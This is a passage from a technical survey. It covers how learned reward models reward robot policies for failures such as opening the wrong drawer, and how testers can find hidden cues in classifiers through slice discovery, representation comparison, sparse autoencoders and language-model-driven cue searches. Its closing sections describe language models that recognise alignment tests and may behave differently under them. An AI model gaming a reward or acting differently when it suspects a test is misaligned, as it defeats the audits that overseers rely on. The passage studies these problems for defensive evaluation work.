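According to the reweighting formula, the starting policy's attempts should show whether a wrong outcome will become more common. Luo and colleagues turn this into a check in which a developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all of them with the reward model. The check predicts that wrong-object failures will become more common if their average reward is higher than that of the attempts they compete with.

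In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt, so its score should be compared with the average for all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. RoboReward-8B gave them 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. It also gave successes an average of 0.95, so its average scores didn't separate wrong-object failures from successes.

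In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. The table gives Robometer's average scores when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target.

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
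|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Robometer scored the target cube slightly higher than the decoy when each was in the same position, but position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, the decoy scored 0.67 and the target 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong stacks. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, whereas training on true success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

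They also tried a third setup, with the target in the first position but a blue decoy in half of the training attempts. Robometer easily distinguished the blue cube from the target, scoring the blue cube at only 0.17 in the second position. The policy chose one position for both colours, and across both colours the target's position scored higher overall. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero, even with the near-red decoy. A simpler calculation that treated each colour separately would have predicted the opposite for the near-red decoy. Using the check therefore requires some knowledge of which choices the policy can make separately.

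The check correctly predicted the results of all nine of the team's main experiments, with seven of the predictions made before training. That is good evidence for the mechanism, though the experiments cover only two tasks. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On videos of the real robot, where people can supply the labels, it also predicted an increase in wrong-object failures. Robometer gave these failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

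The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the drawer policy trained on Robometer, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, and they rose by 10.2 over all eight runs. The formula can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while real training also creates new behaviour. The check also requires someone to think of the wrong outcome beforehand, because a developer who labelled attempts only as successes or failures would have nothing to compare.

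### Putting the other objects back

Wrong-object failures score well because the images show an object that has moved in the expected way. The repair in *CRITICHACK* removes that evidence. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the scene, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show a robot arm in front of a cabinet where no drawer has moved.

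This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on these scores matched those trained on true completion in both success and wrong-object failures. In the stacking setup where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The policies also improved on the real robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

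Two controls make the explanation convincing. When the program re-rendered the images without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. The team also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. That failed in the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule reduced successes to 25 in 512 attempts.

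The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects and a list of the objects the instruction names. In effect, the developer supplies the distinction the reward model lacks. The repair wouldn't catch a robot that handles the right object in the wrong way. It could also cause problems if a task requires moving something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box blocking the drawer.

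### Do better reward models solve the problem?

Lee and colleagues give some reason to expect that they would. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. RoboReward-8B was the most accurate of 22 models on their benchmark of robot videos, with an average error of 0.67 on a five-point scale. On a real robot, training with it raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when people gave the rewards. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with human rewards.

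But this same model increased wrong-object failures in the drawer experiment. The two results are compatible, because a policy's success rate can rise while a particular failure becomes more common. Luo and colleagues also report that the Robometer paper had already found that RoboReward gave high scores to attempts on the wrong object, and that training on those false positives reinforced the mistake.

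Lee and colleagues had tried to teach their models to use the instruction. Most robot videos show successes, so they paired successful videos with commands the robot had not carried out, and also cut copies of those videos to end before the task was finished. Without these examples, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. However, their guidelines suggest a completely different object for the lowest-scoring commands and require the original object for near misses. The training data may therefore contain few cases in which a robot performs the right action on a similar object next to the target.

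Reward models can also score a failure as progress when the robot is working with the right object. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random behaviour, with a model's estimates of progress as the only reward. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro supplied the estimates, many policies reached high estimated progress while their true success rate stayed near zero. The team's own reward model, also called SOLE-R1, describes what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Policies trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for policies trained with GPT-5. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

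The researchers reviewed failed attempts by hand and attributed 42% of GPT-5's errors mainly to falsely detecting success, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a gripper touching an object, and gave too little reward for the policy to learn from. Training it without real failed attempts made its rewards easier to exploit, which fits the finding that RoboReward needed negative examples.

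A merged reward is more dangerous when training starts from random behaviour, because there are hardly any successes to reweight. Suppose 0.1% of initial attempts succeed and earn a reward of 0.60, while 5% are failures that look like success and earn 0.55. If everything else earns 0.20 and the temperature is 0.1, the formula gives 2% successes and 62% failures that look like success.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a vision-language model to judge whether a robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. They left the model unchanged and rewrote its instruction. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program keeps those that give fewer errors on a few demonstrations, counting false positives far more heavily than missed successes.

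On a task where a robot picks up and places a can, the new instructions reduced false positives on the demonstrations from 26.1% to zero, but the share of true successes that the model recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. Under the reweighting formula, this trade-off is worthwhile because successes still receive an average reward of 0.69 and failures receive none, whereas a failure that reliably receives full reward becomes more likely as fast as success does. Policies trained with the new instructions did better in simulation. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained on a hand-written test of success.

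Some of the new instructions made sense only in terms of the model's own categories. One described a blue stick as "red", apparently because of how the gripper looked next to it, and still produced better judgments. However, the demonstrations all ended in success, so their negative examples showed unfinished tasks rather than actions completed on the wrong object. A model could score perfectly on such examples and still make the mistake that Robometer made with the drawers.

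**Higher thresholds.** A developer can also accept only attempts that the reward model is very confident about. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected simulated attempts for training this way in *VLAW*, and report that it greatly reduced false positives. They had also fine-tuned their reward model on labelled attempts from the same tasks. A threshold works if false successes get lower scores than real ones, but with the drawers they often didn't. In one set of 4,464 attempts, a threshold of 0.6 on Robometer's score accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures made up 25% of all attempts but 40% of those accepted. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 also accepted a larger share of wrong-object failures than of successes.

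### When stronger optimization makes a difference

Lowering the temperature makes training optimize the reward more strongly. The table continues the drawer example, first with the original rewards and then with the rewards for success and the wrong drawer swapped. The remaining outcomes are other failures, which still score 0.20.

| Temperature | Success (reward 0.60) | Wrong drawer (reward 0.55) | Success (reward 0.55) | Wrong drawer (reward 0.60) |
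|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 21% | 25% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the two versions look much the same, and success rises in both. Under strong optimization, a difference of 0.05 in reward almost entirely determines which outcome results. The wrong drawer becomes more common and then rarer with the original rewards, while success rises and then collapses with the swapped ones. A developer therefore can't tell from early improvement which of the two will follow. Real attempts of the same kind also vary in score, so the result of strong optimization depends on which outcome has the very highest scores as well as which has the higher average.

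The collapse also happened in a simpler version of the drawer experiment. Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 random noise patterns for the policy to start from. Robometer usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes on these attempts. In two runs that trained the selector on Robometer's reward with one algorithm, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on true completion reached 54 and 58 successes, so the fixed policy could do the task.

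Stopping training early would limit the damage but not prevent it. In the main experiment's second set of runs, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through and by 3.8 points by the end of training.

A divergence can also remain harmless. A reward model that can't tell drawers apart does no harm if the cabinet has only one drawer. The formula multiplies each old probability, so an outcome with a probability of zero stays at zero. The confusion also does little harm if the disputed outcome scores lower than whatever it competes with, as it did when the two cubes changed places. Wrong-object failures did not increase in 9 of the 20 selector runs across both tasks and two reward models.

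But it is hard to be sure that a policy never reaches the disputed cases. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 trials. Suppose that outcome's reward is 0.3 higher than the reward for success, and the policy initially succeeds in 17% of attempts. After training at a temperature of 0.5, the outcome is still about 90 times rarer than success, but at 0.05 it is more than twice as common as success. Real training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, much as a search for adversarial images finds inputs that don't occur among ordinary photographs.

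## Finding divergent categories before deployment

The simplest way to look for a divergence is to run the model on a random sample of the inputs it will get and have people check its answers. If a disputed kind of case makes up a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests include none is $(1-p)^n$. For a case that makes up 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 tests miss it with probability 0.37. After $n$ tests without a disagreement, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of such cases is below roughly $3/n$, so getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

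This assumes that the people checking the answers notice every disagreement. If they notice only half, the same claim takes about 6,000 tests. The bound also applies only to the average over all inputs. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays come from portable machines, 3,000 random scans will include about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 is compatible with an error rate of more than 9% on portable scans. Deliberately testing 300 portable scans and finding no errors would lower that limit to 1%.

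The bound no longer holds once the mix of inputs changes. A case that makes up 0.1% of scans at one hospital could make up 5% at another, and training a policy on a model's scores can make a rare case common. It therefore helps to search for disputed cases deliberately, and the right method depends on whether anyone already suspects a particular cue.

### Testing a cue that someone suspects

When the cue is known, a tester can change it alone and measure how much the model's score moves. If $x_i$ is an original input, $x_i'$ is the edited version and $s$ is the score, the effect is

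$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_i')-s(x_i)\right].$$

Cue suppression, which weakens texture or shape in a photograph, is a test of this kind that measures accuracy instead of a score.

The edit might change the right answer, so people should judge the edited inputs too. Testers also need a sham edit, which disturbs the input in the same way but leaves the cue alone. For example, if they paint over a printed marker on an X-ray, they should paint an equal patch over an unmarked corner of other copies. It also helps to both add the cue where it is absent and remove it where it is present, because a score already near its maximum can't rise much further.

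Changing two cues at once can give the wrong answer even when the edits are perfect. The table gives invented urgency scores for two models on X-rays that show both a chest drain and a portable machine's printed marker.

| Version of the scan | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drain and marker present | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drain removed | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Marker removed | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Both removed | 0.20 | 0.20 |

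A tester who removed both cues to study the drain would attribute model A's 0.40 fall in score to the drain, although removing it alone lowers the score by only 0.05. In model B, either cue is enough to keep the score high, so removing one at a time would suggest that the model relies on neither. Testers who suspect two cues that often occur together need all four versions: both cues, each cue alone, and neither.

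### Clustering a model's errors

If nobody has a cue in mind, one place to start is the model's mistakes. Slice discovery looks for groups of inputs that resemble each other and on which the model does unusually badly. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, applied it to chest X-rays as follows:

1. They run the classifier on labelled scans and record its answers.
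2. A separate pretrained model, BioMedCLIP, turns each scan into a vector. The vector can also cover the radiologist's report and the scan's metadata, such as the direction of the view.
3. A clustering algorithm groups scans that have similar vectors, the same label and the same answer from the classifier.
4. To name a cluster with many errors, a program looks for words that are more prominent in its reports than in those of correctly classified scans of the same class.

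The third step fits $K$ clusters by maximising

$$\sum_i \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(S_j)\,P(u_i\mid S_j)\left[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)\right]^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is a cluster, $u_i$ is a scan's vector, $y_i$ is its label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's answer. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on agreement in label and answer, compared with similarity between scans. Without the bracket, the algorithm would find groups of similar scans whether or not the classifier had trouble with them.

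Liu and colleagues planted three flaws to see whether the method would find them. They trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on data in which tubes and other devices appeared mostly in scans without the condition. They trained a second, for enlarged hearts, on data with very few side views of the condition. For a third classifier, which detected whether a scan showed any finding, they reversed 30% of the positive labels on frontal views. They repeated each experiment 100 times with 300 test scans, a fifth of them from the affected group.

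The table shows what percentage of the ten scans most typical of a slice had the planted attribute, on average. The last row gives the percentage among all misclassified scans, without clustering.

| Information used for clustering | Devices | Side view | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Images and metadata | 64 | 76 | 69 |
| Reports and metadata | 55 | 85 | 74 |
| Metadata | 54 | 91 | 36 |
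| No clustering | 47 | 30 | 67 |

The method recovered the side-view flaw best, with "lateral" as the most distinctive word, but the hospital's metadata already recorded the view. For devices, clustering was only modestly better than looking at all the errors, although words such as "tube" and "line" pointed to the right cue.

The reversed labels were the hardest to find. Only three of the seven combinations of information tested beat the version without clustering, and with metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no usable slice. The most distinctive word was "portable", which was a useful clue only for a reader who knew that portable X-rays are usually frontal views.

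These figures also somewhat overstate how useful the method would be in practice. Each run produced up to five slices, and Liu and colleagues reported the one that best matched the planted flaw. A hospital wouldn't know which slice to look at. Slice discovery doesn't solve the sampling problem either. A type of case that occurs in 0.1% of scans would appear about three times in a random sample of 3,000, which is too few to form a cluster.

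The choice of method matters a lot. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing methods on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, where errors are known to concentrate on birds against the wrong background. Among the ten most typical images in each method's closest-matching slices, 53% came from the right groups for the best method and 5% for the two worst. Even for the best method, only 5% of all the images in those slices came from the right groups.

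Their own method scored about 80% on the ten most typical images. It needs a network that first predicts a list of human-named concepts and then uses only those to choose the class. The list in this test included the background, so someone had already thought of the relevant cue and labelled it.

### Comparing two representations

Errors can only be clustered where there are labels to reveal them. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, avoid this by comparing two models and looking for groups of images that one of them has and the other lacks. For each image, their method (RDX) ranks all the others by closeness, once in each model. If an image is the $a$-th closest in model A and the $b$-th closest in model B, the pair gets the score

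$$g = \tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{a-b}{\min(a,b)}\right).$$

The fraction is −100 for ranks 1 and 101, but only −0.2 for ranks 500 and 600. The method therefore concentrates on images that are close neighbours in at least one model. It clusters the images that are much closer in A than in B, shows the user a small grid from each cluster, and then repeats this with A and B swapped.

The researchers tested RDX on differences they had built in. They trained two networks on the same handwritten digits, some of them upside down. The first network had to give each upside-down digit its usual label, while the second had to give it a new one. RDX's grids correctly showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s. When the researchers deleted the "spotted wing" score from a bird model's representation, a grid for the reduced version mixed birds with and without spotted wings.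 Standard methods, which describe each model separately, produced indistinguishable grids for the original and reduced bird models.

On real models, RDX showed that DINOv2 separates two visibly different kinds of gibbon that the original DINO mixes. But a difference between models doesn't show which is closer to people, or whether the difference affects any decision. In a comparison of maple species, only some of the differences corresponded to differences in classification. A grid of images also can't easily show a gradual property such as roundness.

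RDX can't show a cue that both models use, which is a more serious limitation for finding divergences. If two encoders both group chest X-rays by hospital, subtracting one from the other removes the grouping that the tester needs to see. A tester could get around this by replacing the second model's ranks with ranks from human similarity judgments. The calculation would be the same, but it would need judgments about many pairs.

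### Sparse autoencoders as a source of candidates

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's representation into parts that people may be able to name. It is a small network that turns a vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. One version minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Each position in $z$ is a feature. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers or a language model look at the inputs that give it the highest values.

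Sparse autoencoders have had some disappointing results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the original representation. This makes sense, because a reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the representation it came from. If a tester already suspects a cue, a linear probe is usually the better choice.

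Peng and colleagues argue that the features are more useful for proposing concepts nobody had thought of. In one study they cite, researchers looked for features that predicted which chatbot responses people preferred, and found that people often preferred toxic ones. Once a feature has suggested a concept, people can label the data for that concept directly, without using the feature, so even a feature that misses half the relevant texts can lead to a sound finding. Failing to find a suspicious feature is much weaker evidence, because the autoencoder may spread the cue across many features or leave it out of the reconstruction.

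### Language models that propose and test cues

Language models can also suggest cues in words for other programs to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A program keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. A second language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing their meaning. The method counts the pattern as a shortcut only if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

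UNMASK was first tested on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had shown that such classifiers rely on shared words and on negation. UNMASK found ten patterns, including these two, and the editing test confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar but more robust model. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the training data, but neither classifier relied on it. A tester who looked only at the dataset would have wrongly reported that they did.

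On a dataset of toxic comments, classifiers were already known to associate mentions of certain groups with toxicity. UNMASK found words for six of the eight groups without using the group labels, but it missed "male" and "female". A simpler method, which ranks single words by how well they predict toxicity, produced only insults and found none of the eight groups. Retraining BERT's last layer with UNMASK's patterns raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier study achieved with human group labels.

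UNMASK's editing test doesn't always isolate the effect of a single pattern, because when a text contained several, the language model removed them together. All ten patterns in the toxicity data passed the test, but one failed for BERT when the edits removed only one pattern at a time. Of 100 edits checked by hand, 94 kept the right label. UNMASK is also limited to patterns that a short piece of code can detect, so it can't find a topic or a writing style. In one part of a preference dataset, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical filter, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that either there was no shortcut or the method couldn't express it.

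*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for the cues an image classifier relies on, using only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a prompt, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the picture for the class under study. The language model then revises the prompt to raise the score, for up to 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full search takes around four hours per class.

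The method found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds, which matches the known background problem in Waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues then used CLIP to sort the training images by these words and retrained the classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true group labels. This result also depends on how well CLIP recognises the backgrounds. The search worked badly for the howler monkey class, whose photographs contain a lot of dense foliage with subtle textures. Such a cue is hard to put into words, so changing the words barely changed the score.

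An exhaustive token search can show which single words a reward model favours, but not why it prefers one full answer to another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to explain such preferences. The explainer gets two answers and proposes a behaviour that is more pronounced in the higher-scoring one, such as repeating details from the question. Another language model then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls.

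Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of proposals would pass. So the explainers find real influences on the score, but more than half of their proposals fail at least one test.

The team identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, sounding decisive and quoting precise uncertainty. In their illustrations, five of the six make the answer longer. The editing model had instructions to keep the length similar, but this is hard when the edit adds something, so length may explain part of the effect.

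The reward models had no planted biases, so the study can't show how many biases the explainer missed. Training on examples that targeted the six biases raised one reward model's score on a test of exploitable flaws from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases added only about 2.5 points.

### When the tools have the same blind spot

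Nearly all of these methods use one model to describe another. BioMedCLIP measures which X-rays are similar, language models select which patterns to propose, and an image generator turns prompts into images. Each of these models has its own learned categories. CLIP gives nearly the same vector to a rabbit facing left and one facing right, so a tool that clusters CLIP's vectors would probably miss a classifier's failure if it occurred only on rabbits facing left.

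A tool can also find the right images and give them the wrong name. Konforti and colleagues describe a slice of photographs of women whose sex a classifier had misidentified. One naming tool labelled the slice "native" and another labelled it "man". A developer who relied on either label would have collected the wrong new photographs.

A related problem affects UNBOX, which reports that a classifier's snorkel class responds to water and waves. This is plausible, but some of the association could come from the image generator, since a generator trained on web photographs will often draw water around a snorkel even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Testing the classifier on real photographs of snorkels on dry land would settle whether it does. In RewardExplainer, a language model also helped classify which of the reward model's preferences were unrelated to quality. If that language model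 also rates confident answers too highly, it may not list confidence as a bias.

Using tools from different developers helps somewhat. In UNMASK, GPT-4o made the edits and a model from another family, Qwen3-32B, checked them. But capable models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, so a second model is a less independent check than a second person would be. BiLRP avoids the naming step by tracing the similarity between images back to regions within them, but someone then has to recognise what is in those regions.

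### What people can and can't see

Human raters can break this circle only if they understand what they see. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this understanding with 377 people and six vision transformers. They extracted features from each model with sparse autoencoders and showed participants images that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps of where it responds. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table covers the five models of similar size.

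| Model | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood the supervised model's features best. DINOv2 is the most worrying, because participants were most confident about its features but had the lowest pointing score and agreed least about what the features were. An auditor who looks at a grid of images for a DINOv2 feature and feels sure of the theme may well be wrong. It is safer to ask auditors to predict how the feature will respond to a new image and then check the prediction.

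Models were easier to understand when their features responded to small, well-defined regions, and when they matched people's broad similarity judgments. Accuracy on standard tasks didn't predict how easy a model was to understand. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six models, but they give no reason to expect that better encoders will be easier to audit.

People's judgments can also improve slice discovery directly. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, start from a few examples of a slice and train a small classifier to find the rest. At each step, the program selects the examples with the least certain predictions, and an annotator labels whether they belong to the slice. On a dataset of online comments, the method identified one slice with 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Slices about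 identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices defined by readers' reactions, such as comments that made people sad.

These experiments used existing labels instead of human annotators, so the answers were always available and consistent. Real annotators would disagree on some comments. Even so, the study suggests that a few hundred human judgments can help a lot in identifying a slice once someone has noticed the first few examples, though they don't help with a slice that nobody has noticed.

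### Language models that recognise a test

Every test described so far assumes that the model treats an input the same way in testing as in use. This is becoming doubtful for language models. In the simulations that followed Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models more often suspected they were in an alignment test.

A model may behave differently when it classifies an input as a likely test. If it does, 3,000 tests without misbehaviour limit only how often it misbehaves on inputs it classifies that way. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Changing one cue at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may classify both the original and the changed input as tests. Testers can make their inputs more realistic, for example by using records of real conversations, but they can't easily prove that this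 worked.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) describes audits before deployment as one part of oversight, along with monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. If a model can recognise tests, monitoring and investigations have to supply some of the evidence that an audit can't. An image classifier is easier to test because it has no obvious way to tell a test scan from an ordinary one.

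### An order of work for a chest X-ray model

Suppose a hospital wants a triage model that picks out the X-rays a radiologist should read first. The developer has fitted a classifier to the representations of a pretrained encoder. The work could go in this order:

1. **Settle the human category.** Several radiologists independently decide which of a few hundred difficult scans are urgent. The hospital can then say where there is an agreed category for the model to match, and where the radiologists themselves need a clearer rule.

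2. **Test a random sample.** Radiologists check the model's answers on 3,000 recent scans from this hospital. If they find 12 serious mistakes, the hospital can claim a rate of between about 0.2% and 0.7% on its current mix of scans. It can't claim anything about another hospital.

3. **Test the groups people can already name.** These include portable and fixed machines, front and side views, and scans with and without tubes. If the model misses none of 300 urgent scans in a group, the hospital can claim a miss rate below about 1% for that group.

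4. **Vary the suspected cues.** The developer paints over printed markers and, on other copies, covers equal patches elsewhere. A clear difference justifies the claim that the model relies on markers. If there is no difference, the developer can say only that any effect in these scans is smaller than the test could detect.

5. **Search for other cues.** Slice discovery runs on the errors from the earlier steps, using image vectors from at least two different encoders as well as reports and metadata. RDX compares the encoder with another one. Anything this turns up is a candidate, and the developer can't yet claim that the model uses it.

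6. **Measure how good the search is.** The developer trains copies of the classifier with planted flaws, as Liu and colleagues did, and gives them to testers who don't know what the flaws are. If the testers find a certain kind of flaw in 80 of 100 copies, the developer can claim roughly that chance of finding a similar flaw of the same size. The claim doesn't extend to kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

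7. **Confirm the candidates on new scans.** Radiologists look at the images before seeing the tool's name for the group, and the developer then varies the cue alone. Using scans that played no part in the search guards against patterns that arose by chance. A candidate that passes is a confirmed cue, and the hospital can say how much it changes the urgency score.

8. **Run the model silently, then repeat the tests after changes.** For some weeks the model scores incoming scans without affecting the order in which radiologists read them. This supports a claim about performance under real working conditions during that period. A new scanner, a new group of patients or an updated encoder means going back to the second step. If the developer later wants to train another system on the urgency scores, that calls for the separate check before optimization.
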